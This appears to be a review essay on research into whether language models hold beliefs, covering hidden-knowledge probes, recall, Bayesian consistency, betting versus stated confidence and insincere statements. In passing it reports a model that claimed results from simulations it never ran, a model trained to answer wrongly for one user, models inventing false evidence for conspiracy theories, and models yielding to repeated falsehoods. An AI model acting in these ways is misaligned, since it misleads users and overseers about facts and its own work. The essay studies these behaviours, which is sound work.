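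In this example the model has no real doubt about Canberra. It is just unlikely to use the longer phrase. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried two other output-based scores. One adjusts for the answer's length. The other is the probability that the model, when asked whether a candidate answer is correct, says that it is. The second score always did best, which suggests that models are better at checking answers than at producing them.

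The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label a musician recorded for. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it hadn't come up. The probe gave a higher *K* than the best output-based score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

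In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 per cent when counting only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 0.01. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as cases where a model knows an answer perfectly but can't generate it.

"Perfectly" is too strong a word for a *K* of 1, because *K* measures whether right answers rank above wrong ones and doesn't require confidence in them. One of the paper's examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, so *K* was 1. Ranking both right answers above the wrong ones is a real achievement here, but the probe gave "Volvo Buses"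 only a 0.465 chance of being correct, and "Volvo" 0.08. A person who gave those numbers would be saying that each answer was probably wrong.

### Could the probe supply the knowledge?

Gekhman and colleagues had to train their probe on answers labeled right or wrong. The probe could in principle have learned facts from those labels that the model didn't have, and the researchers would then have mistakenly attributed those facts to the model.

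The probe can't have just memorized the answers. Gekhman and colleagues removed any training question that appeared in the test, and for questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was the answer to a test question. Learning who married one person doesn't help identify who married another. The probe was also a simple linear classifier, and it did almost as well with half the training data.

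It is also unlikely that the probe just learned to favour answers to which the model assigns high probability. It could have learned this in training, where the right answers were the model's first choices and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. But such a probe would have ranked an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples near the bottom, and this probe ranked it at the top.

More general clues are harder to rule out. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions in their own words, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted whether a conclusion was correct about as well as a probe, or better. The models often failed by writing fragments, which were obviously wrong. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the answers were short names, which leave fewer clues of this kind, but they don't report how well a similar classifier does without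 the model's activations.

Probes trained to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly detect some information specific to that model, but much of what they detect is how hard the question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that probes using a different model's activations did about as well overall as probes using the model's own, because the models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

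This can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because *K* compares answers to the same question. After accounting for difficulty, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations recorded early in a model's reasoning added little when comparing answers to different questions, but still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

A model's output scores can reveal knowledge that its answers don't. Villuri and colleagues' smallest model answered yes to all 1,200 conclusions, so its answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. But its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was larger for a randomly chosen valid conclusion than for a randomly chosen invalid one 89 per cent of the time. A probe ranked the valid conclusion higher 96 per cent of the time. The model always said yes only because the difference between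 its scores was always above zero. Raising the threshold from zero to a fixed higher number increased its accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the score difference was less than 1 percentage point.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That seems right for their yes-or-no task, but a bad threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged, and *K* depends only on the order. Their warning that a gap may reflect the researchers' choice of outputs as much as the model still applies. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as knowledge beyond what *any* output-based score shows, but they tried only three such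 scores. Asking the models to check each answer made Llama's gap much smaller, and a better question might have reduced it further.

Other comparisons gave mixed results. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes consistently picked the right option more often than the models did. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to output-based information improved error detection only slightly on one task and by 3 to 6 points on another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 points at most over predictions from the prompt alone.

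We can therefore be fairly confident that these models contain some information about right answers they don't give, but much less confident about how much. Even a perfect probe would show only that an investigator can read the information, which might still have no effect on what the model does.

### Encoding and recall

Researchers can also separate having a fact from producing it without training a probe. Calderon and colleagues used only models' answers, which let them test models whose activations aren't public. They say a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in a setting like the one where it probably learned it. They took a Wikipedia passage, usually about 100 words long, and cut it off just before the last piece of the fact, such as the name of the club where Oasis first played. The model had to complete the passage or answer a question placed at the end of it. They counted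 a fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

A model counted as knowing a fact only if it correctly answered each of four questions more than half the time without the passage. Two of the questions were direct and two were reversed. When a model encodes a fact but doesn't know it by this standard, the failure is one of recall.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models then available, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Smaller models encoded fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model didn't encode fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. With obscure facts, the problem was mainly recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from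 the most-visited. It could recall 63 per cent of the facts it encoded from the least-visited pages, compared with 85 per cent from the most-visited.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two questions, but counts as knowing it only if it succeeds on all four. Suppose the model has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on each question, with or without the passage, independently of the others. It would then encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent, even though every question is equally hard. The same arithmetic exaggerates the effect of obscurity. If the chance is 96 per cent for famous facts and 89 per cent for obscure ones, the model will know 85 per cent of the famous facts and 63 per cent of the obscure ones. Real answers about the same fact aren't independent,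 so the true effect must be smaller, but the reported figures probably still overstate the role of recall failure.

The passage might also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing facts that a reader couldn't guess from the passage, and by not letting the model reason during the encoding test. If they succeeded, their results support *Inside-Out* without raising the worry about probes, because there was no classifier that could have supplied the missing fact. The results suggest that some "hidden" knowledge may be knowledge the right context would bring out.

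### What reasoning before answering changes

Many current models can write out some reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. This helps with long calculations, but it can also help models recall facts that don't need to be worked out, such as the name of a club. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the models designed for thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that they didn't encode. This is good evidence that the distinction between encoding and recall is real, even if the definitions exaggerate its size.

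A correct answer can also be evidence about whether a model knew the answer before it started to reason. If a model reasons for a while and then correctly gives the year when someone entered a hall of fame, it usually can't have calculated the year from other facts, as a person calculates 17 × 23, so it must already have had the year stored in some form.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why thinking helps a model answer factual questions. One is that it gives the model more computation. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Writing the sentence once helped less.

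The other reason is that recalling related facts helps a model recall the answer, much as it does for people. Without reasoning, Gemini wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra as the tenth. The researchers then switched reasoning off and put the facts from that list in the prompt, except the one that gave the answer. Gemini again named Birendra. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

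The model supplies the facts in its reasoning itself, so they may be false. On the first set of questions, Gemini's final answer was right 41 per cent of the time when all of these facts were true, and 26 per cent when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71 and 32 per cent. Some of the difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, so question difficulty, which could produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, doesn't explain all of it. A model can therefore store the right answer and still reason its way to a wrong one.

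A wrong answer after thinking is better evidence that a model lacks a fact than a quick wrong answer is, but it still isn't strong evidence. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models don't reason in the way that best helps them recall facts unless someone prompts or trains them to. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 had encoded more than 70 per cent of the facts that it failed to recall even after thinking.

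## Whether a model's answers and decisions fit a single belief

Researchers can't grade a single estimate that a patient has a 40 per cent chance of kidney disease the way they can grade an answer about the tenth king of Nepal, whose identity they know. The estimate is compatible with the patient having the disease or not having it. But they can check whether it fits the model's other estimates and its decisions. This check doesn't require knowing the truth, so a model with a consistent but badly mistaken view of kidney disease would pass.

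### Belief in words and belief in choices

The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that a person's degree of belief is how far she is prepared to act on it, and that the odds at which she will bet can measure it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, she chooses as if she had a definite degree of belief in each claim, gave each outcome a definite value, and picked the option with the highest value on average. The proof uses only her choices, not what she says about her beliefs.

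Suppose a model says that an event has a 40 per cent chance of happening. Someone then offers it a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't, and the model declines. If the event has probability *p*, the expected value of the bet is

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1.

This is zero when *p* is 1/3, so an agent that cares only about its average number of points should accept the bet if its degree of belief is above 1/3. At 0.4 the bet is worth +0.2 points, so the model's words and its choice conflict.

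The conflict depends on assuming that the model is indifferent to risk. If losing a point matters to it one and a half times as much as winning one, the bet is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1.5 = −0.1, and the model is right to decline. A choice reflects what an agent wants as well as what it believes, so a single refusal can't show that the stated 40 per cent was insincere or meaningless.

More choices can help rule out explanations. Suppose the model accepts the same bet on a different event, to which it gives a probability of only 35 per cent. A dislike of losing points can't explain both decisions, because the same number of points is at stake in each. More likely, the model chose partly at random, or its choices don't depend on the percentages it states.

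### Whether the probabilities fit together

A model's stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for such conflicts using the Dutch book, an idea that goes back to Ramsey. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives 0.6 to France winning a match and 0.5 to France not winning it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if France wins, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if France doesn't. The two tickets cost her $1.10 and pay exactly $1 between them, so she loses 10 cents whatever the result.

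Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of future events and checked whether the answers followed three rules. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 1. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. A broader event should be at least as probable as a narrower one, so a film can't be more likely to score at least 95 per cent on a review site than at least 90. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every model broke each rule more than half the time. When they asked related questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

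Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models know the rules but have no lasting common representation to apply them to. That seems right, but it makes the good results weaker evidence of belief. A model that can see it has just given France a 0.6 probability of winning can subtract this from 1, whatever it thinks of France's chances. Separate conversations better test whether the model had a degree of belief before anyone asked. Treating each conversation as a different believer doesn't easily excuse the failures there, since they all had the same evidence.

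A model's degrees of belief should also change as Bayes' theorem requires when it gets new evidence. Suppose a model gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.2 and says that a certain test result is four times as likely if the diagnosis is correct as if it is wrong. The result should raise the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a probability of 0.5. If the model says 0.35 after seeing the result, its three statements are inconsistent. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured gaps of this kind by comparing models' conclusions with those implied by their own starting probabilities and their own views of the evidence. Some ways of giving a model evidence led to nearly exact updates, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

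The rules of thumb often worked better on the tasks than exact calculation. Chen and colleagues take this to show that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. If a model overstates how strong the evidence from a test result is, exact calculation carries the error into the conclusion, and a rough adjustment may end up closer to the truth. So a violation of Bayes' theorem doesn't show that the final number is a bad measure of what the model believes, because the mistake may be in what the model said about the evidence.

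According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), larger and more capable pretrained models update their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. The paper measures consistency by the correlation between a model's actual changes in probability and the changes the theorem requires. This test is fairly lenient, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same measure in games where players have incomplete information, and found that the correlation fell as the games went on.

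Models are much more consistent when they reason before answering. In one of Filbry and colleagues' experiments, models played Twenty Questions, trying to identify an animal. The researchers used Bayes' theorem to combine a model's estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal, then compared the result with the model's overall view of which animals were still plausible. The two soon diverged when models answered without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions when it reasoned first.

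In another experiment, models had to identify invented proteins from laboratory measurements, with all the relevant probabilities given in the prompt. Models that reasoned got almost exactly the right probabilities, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. A harder version needed a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and did as well as an ideal reasoner. This shows that models can now solve difficult probability problems, which they can do without having any view of their own about the subject. Twenty Questions is more relevant to belief because the numbers in that game came from the model.

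### Bets against stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested whether models act on the confidence they express. In a preliminary test, they described a market that gave a fair coin a 25 per cent chance of landing heads. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models put all their money on heads, which is the bet that maximises expected winnings.

The researchers then took real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They obtained each model's confidence from its stated probability or from the probabilities of its answer tokens, and separately asked the model to bet against the market's odds. No model bet more than 79 per cent of the time on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time.

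The betting prompt included the market's probability, which a sensible forecaster would take into account, but this should usually make a model bet less, not bet the other way. If it thought an event had a 70 per cent chance and the market said 50, it might settle on 60, and "yes" would still be the better bet. The bets were not simply random either. When the researchers changed the goal from maximising expected money to maximising its logarithm, which calls for more cautious bets, the directions of each model's bets under the two goals correlated at about 0.9. The bets agreed with each other much better than with the stated confidence, which suggests that something fairly stable was guiding them.

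Pal and colleagues also gave models trivia questions and a search tool, and told them the tool would always return reliable information. The less confident a model was, the more often it should have searched. Most models showed this tendency only moderately, and a few hardly at all. Models were similarly inconsistent when a user challenged their answers. Calibration did little to predict which models would act on their confidence. Its correlation with consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, compared with 0.51 for accuracy on the task.

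*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a related failure when wrong answers carried a penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining to answer earns nothing. Answering is then worthwhile only when confidence is above 90 per cent. The models kept answering even when penalties were high, and would have scored better if they had declined whenever their stated confidence was too low. Their stated confidence therefore contained useful information, but it had too little influence on their decisions.

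Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between confidence and action, and think both are probably partly right. The measures of confidence may all be too poor to capture the quantity a model acts on. Or there may be no such quantity, and a model may work out what to do afresh in each situation. Their experiments can't separate these explanations, because each compares one imperfect measurement with one action. The models they tested are also well behind current ones.

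### Testing a belief without knowing what the model wants

The refused bet was hard to interpret because the model's attitude to losing points was unknown. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by setting out two conditions that a stated probability must meet if it is the belief behind an agent's decisions. The conditions apply whatever the agent's preferences are, and even if it sometimes chooses at random.

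The first condition is that the stated probability should reflect everything relevant that the agent knows about the question. For example, a model might give each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease and diagnose it in 40 of them. Of those 40, 18 have the disease, as do 12 of the other 60. The model is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But 45 per cent of those it diagnosed are ill, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, so its decisions reflect something about the patients that its stated probability left out.

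The other condition is that, as the model's stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that anyone can test in this way. If a model meets both, some roughly rational agent with that belief would behave exactly as the model does.

They tried this on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, they asked the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither could influence the other. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

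All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, but some failed it only slightly. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15 per cent for Llama. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six were borderline, and only one, Llama on fever, clearly violated it.

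Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. If a quarter of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 40 per cent chance of a disease and non-smokers 20 per cent, it should give a patient whose smoking status isn't stated 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 per cent. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a standard statistical program trained on the true probabilities. The models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities didn't necessarily follow the rule well. This makes sense, since people can act according to their beliefs even when those beliefs are slightly inconsistent with each other.

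Passing such tests is weak evidence of sincerity. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to not being refuted than to being proved right, and that a clever enough deceiver could pass. Both conditions are needed because an agent that stated random numbers and acted at random would meet the first, since its decisions would reveal nothing about the patients, but would fail the second.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

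All of these studies start with a stated probability and test whether the model's behaviour fits it. Smolin and Wilder instead treat the stated probability as one piece of evidence among many. They suppose that the model has a degree of belief about each case, a single hidden number between 0 and 1, and that each of its outputs reflects this number imperfectly. If they are right, they should be able to estimate the number from some outputs and use it to predict the others.

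They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's details, such as age and blood pressure history, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result. For each case, they asked the model for 16 outputs, each in a separate prompt.

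| Type of output | Number | Version for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | How probable is it that the patient has the disease? |
| Choice from a scale | 2 | "Very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges of probability |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should the patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
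| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient |

The last three rows show the same decision in different words. An agent indifferent to risk should say yes to each if its degree of belief is above 1/3. The other versions had matching thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder had to restrict how the hidden number could affect the outputs, because a flexible enough formula could encode almost any behaviour in a single number. They used a logistic link, which relates the odds of choosing an action to the odds of the belief. If *z* is the degree of belief and *t* is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, then

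odds of saying yes = [odds of *z* / odds of *t*]^*b*.

The odds of a probability are that probability divided by 1 minus that probability. *b* is always positive, so a higher degree of belief makes "yes" more likely. A larger *b* makes the probability of "yes" change more sharply around the threshold. Smolin and Wilder estimated *t* and *b* for each kind of decision from the model's behaviour.

The refused bet illustrates the effect of *b*. With *z* = 0.4 and *t* = 1/3, the corresponding odds are 0.667 and 0.5, and their ratio is 1.33. If *b* is 2, the odds of accepting are 1.78, a probability of 64 per cent, so a refusal is not very surprising. If *b* is 10, the probability of accepting is 95 per cent, so a refusal is good evidence that the model's degree of belief is below 0.4 or its threshold is above 1/3.

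The researchers fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on new ones. They estimated the hidden number from the model's three probability judgments and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the weak ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing a more complicated link made almost no difference.

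In a stronger test, Smolin and Wilder used the formulas to predict kinds of decision they had not been fitted to. They fitted the formulas on two of the three wordings and predicted decisions for the third, or fitted them on two subject areas and predicted decisions in the remaining one. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the wording and the subject were new. This suggests that the method had learned more than a model's habits with particular prompts.

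For the best models, using the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that came from using all the other outputs together. This looks very different from Pal and colleagues' results. The models probably explain part of the difference, since Smolin and Wilder also found that weak models' stated probabilities were poor guides to their decisions. The questions may also have contributed. Smolin and Wilder asked models to reason before every answer and offered a simple yes or no, while Pal and colleagues sometimes measured confidence from a single letter and then asked for a bet against a market.

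Weaker models also showed framing effects, meaning that the wording of a decision changed their choices even though the stakes were equivalent. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the matching decision about screening. A model with a betting threshold of 45 per cent would state 40 per cent and refuse our bet every time *b* was large enough. A single degree of belief would predict both the statement and the refusal, even though they would seem to conflict. Smolin and Wilder note that such a model might just be averse to risk. These effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose thresholds were close to the ones in the instructions.

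### Whether good predictions show belief

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that the hidden number is a belief, as Smolin and Wilder admit. A simple program could give each patient a risk score based on age and blood pressure, and use the score to answer all 16 questions. That one hidden number would predict the program's outputs almost perfectly, but few people would say that the program believed anything about the patient. For an interpretationist, the case that the language model has beliefs is much stronger, because no short list of rules predicts what it does across medicine, Werewolf and social science. A representationalist will still want to know what inside the model produces the pattern.

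Better models are more consistent, but that doesn't settle the matter either. They may have more coherent beliefs, or they may be better at imitating people who do. The experiment does show that, for the capable models on these tasks, a stated probability is connected to what the model does next. The sceptic has to explain why that connection holds so widely.

Some inconsistency is also compatible with belief. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, points out that studying people's irrational behaviour through an idealised lens has produced useful ideas, such as satisficing (settling for an option that is good enough). Nobody concludes from framing effects that people have no beliefs. The comparison gives only limited support to the claim that models have beliefs, because we have other reasons to think that people do.

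The experiment also covers only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. One number is enough to describe a degree of belief about such a question, so the hypothesis of a single hidden number is easy to state and test. But a full description of someone's beliefs about seven suspects in a game of Werewolf needs a probability for every possible combination of werewolves, and Smolin and Wilder asked about only one player at a time. Most ordinary beliefs also have consequences for other beliefs. Someone who thinks Jamie is the werewolf should reinterpret what Jamie said an hour ago, and a test with one number per case can't show whether a model would do that.

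### Different reasoning, different beliefs

A model that reasons before it answers can reason differently each time about the same case. Smolin and Wilder used this to ask whether a degree of belief belongs to the model in general or to one run of it. They took 30 cases in each subject area and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each. The instructions didn't ask for a number. They then sampled five stated probabilities from the end of each piece, for a total of 25 per case.

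About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which reasoning the model had happened to write first. Probabilities that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike than those that followed different pieces. Suppose one piece focuses on a patient's age and leads to answers around 40 per cent, while another focuses on his normal blood pressure and leads to answers around 20 per cent. A bet at 2 to 1 would be attractive after the first piece but not after the second, even though the patient and the model are the same.

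For each case, the researchers then collected all 16 outputs after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Outputs usually predicted others that followed the same piece of reasoning better than those that followed a different piece. They were still usually of some use in predicting the latter, as expected if the shared weights give the runs similar views to start with. So a stated 40 per cent is good evidence of how that conversation will continue and weaker evidence of what the model would say if someone started again.

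This fits the view that separate conversations can be separate believers, but doesn't prove it. A different model that read the same reasoning might also say 40 per cent, because the reasoning supports that figure. The reasoning may determine the answer as a written report determines what its readers conclude, without a lasting belief in either case.

### How much evidence stands behind a belief

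Two people can have the same degree of belief and respond differently to new evidence. Suppose Ann has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and Ben has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. If they started with no idea how often it lands heads, a standard calculation gives the probability of heads as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* heads in *n* tosses. Both now say 0.5 and would accept the same bets. If the next toss is heads, Ann should raise her probability to 3/5, or 0.60, but Ben should raise his only to 22/43, or about 0.51. Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions would not distinguish Ann from Ben, because they all concern what someone believes before seeing further evidence.

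Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call this difference the weight of a belief, and measure it in tosses. They gave models evidence about a coin, added 16 new tosses, and estimated how much the old evidence (*a*) and the new tosses (*S*) each influenced the final answer. The weight is

*w* = 16 × *a*/*S*.

An ideal reasoner who has already seen 64 tosses gives them four times as much influence as 16 new ones, so its belief has a weight of 64. If a model gives the old and new tosses equal influence, its belief has a weight of only 16, however many tosses it had already seen.

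The researchers gave nine openly available models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same 64 tosses in two forms. One listed every result in order, and the other gave only the number of heads and tails. An ideal reasoner would treat the two as equivalent. But when the models answered without reasoning first, their answers gave the list the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses, depending on the model and the question, and the summary the weight of between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

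Li and colleagues also compared cases where the record and the summary had led a model to nearly identical estimates. After the same 16 new tosses, the estimates moved apart in five of the six models they tested this way. In four of them, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In the fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far. Two answers of 55 per cent from one model could therefore be equally useful for predicting its next bet but of little use for predicting its bet after more tosses.

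In the smaller models, even the current estimate depended on how it was asked for. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue the list of results, the probability it gave to heads followed the record of 64 tosses fairly well. When it had to estimate how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads, its answer hardly depended on the record. When the prompt instead stated how often the coin landed heads, the model's estimate followed this figure, but the probability it gave to heads in continuing the list did not. It is hard to say which of the two was the model's degree of belief about the coin.

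To explain this, Li and colleagues propose that these models keep an answer but not the amount of evidence behind it, and work out that amount again each time from the text in front of them. The effect of reasoning supports this. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then carried as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count.

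The explanation may not apply to every leading model. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record, but Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the summary and the record each a weight near 64. Claude reasoned before answering, and the researchers couldn't switch this off. They couldn't tell from the replies alone whether these models had kept track of the evidence all along or had recounted the tosses just before answering.

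## Saying something without believing it

The tests with bets and coin tosses treated a stated probability as the model's own estimate and checked whether its other outputs were consistent with it. But models also write things they would deny if asked directly. A user may have told the model to argue one side of a question, insisted on a mistake until it agreed, or given it a role to play. Training may also have taught it to produce a certain sentence regardless of what it believes.

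All of these weaken an output as evidence of belief, because they make a model that lacks the belief more likely to produce the output. The table shows this with invented numbers for the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

| Circumstances | Chance of the sentence if the model believes it | Chance if the model believes it is Canberra | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral question | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 |
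| An instruction to argue for Sydney | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 |
| A user who keeps insisting on Sydney | 0.99 | 0.33 | 3 |
| The part of a student who is sure it is Sydney | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Training to repeat the sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

When a model is instructed to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, or is playing a character who would say so, the statement can be worthless as evidence of what it believes, since a capable model will comply whichever city it thinks is the capital. If a user pressures the model to agree that it is Sydney, the response is still some evidence, because a model that believes the capital is Canberra may refuse. Suppose a model that believes it is Canberra refuses with probability 0.67, and one that believes it is Sydney refuses with probability 0.01. A refusal then favours Canberra by 67 to 1, while agreement favours Sydney by only 3 to 1.

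Text that a model repeats from its training is the hardest case to notice, because nothing in the conversation reveals it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mentions a model that researchers had trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. The model may be acting on a learned reflex while still having the right answers, or the training may have led it to believe that the right answer depends on who is asking. Alice can't tell which from the false answer she sees. Models also sometimes deny having abilities that they plainly use in other conversations, perhaps because developers trained them to refuse certain requests. If a model would deny an ability whatever it believed, the denial is evidence only of how it was trained.

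### Arguing either side

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows how far an instruction can determine what a model argues. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot. For each conversation, the researchers chose at random whether to tell the chatbot to argue for or against the theory.

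In one experiment, the standard version of GPT-4o followed instructions to persuade people of a conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of conversations, and instructions to talk them out of one in 99 per cent. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The side GPT-4o took was therefore almost no evidence of what it believed about chemtrails or the attacks of 9/11. People also could not have judged its sincerity by how convincing it was. Their belief in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by about 12 points when GPT-4o argued for it and fell by about 13 when GPT-4o argued against it, and they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger.

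Another of the experiments gives more evidence of what GPT-4o took to be true. The researchers told it to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction contained no facts about any conspiracy, yet the share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. GPT-4o must have been able to recognise some false claims, so without the instruction it had probably been making claims that it would have called false if asked. However, another AI model with web access did the fact-checking, and GPT-4o may also have kept to safer subjects. In 15 per cent of these conversations, it no longer argued for the theory, and often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against it.

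When the model did argue for a theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Even when it was told to be truthful, belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points on average. A model could therefore believe every sentence it wrote without believing the conclusion, and checking each sentence for sincerity would not reveal this.

Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models, which they explicitly allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro argued for the theories in 88 to 97 per cent of the conversations where they were told to. Claude's claims were false 41 per cent of the time, Grok's 82 per cent and Gemini's 89 per cent. GPT-5.2 complied only 21 per cent of the time and usually argued against the theory instead.

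GPT-5.2's refusals may not be evidence of what it believed. If OpenAI had trained it to oppose conspiracy theories in general, it would have argued against them whether or not it found them plausible, and its refusals would be as uninformative as GPT-4o's compliance. A better test would be to give it some conspiracies that really happened and see whether it argued for those.

### Giving way to a user

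A user who repeats a claim without adding anything gives a model almost no new evidence. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes a test of such repetition on seven models by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. They put each of 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", to a model 50 times in the same conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the falsehood in 0.08 per cent of its responses, while GPT-3.5 did so in 12.3 per cent, the highest rate. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first, but by the fiftieth repetition it affirmed 18.

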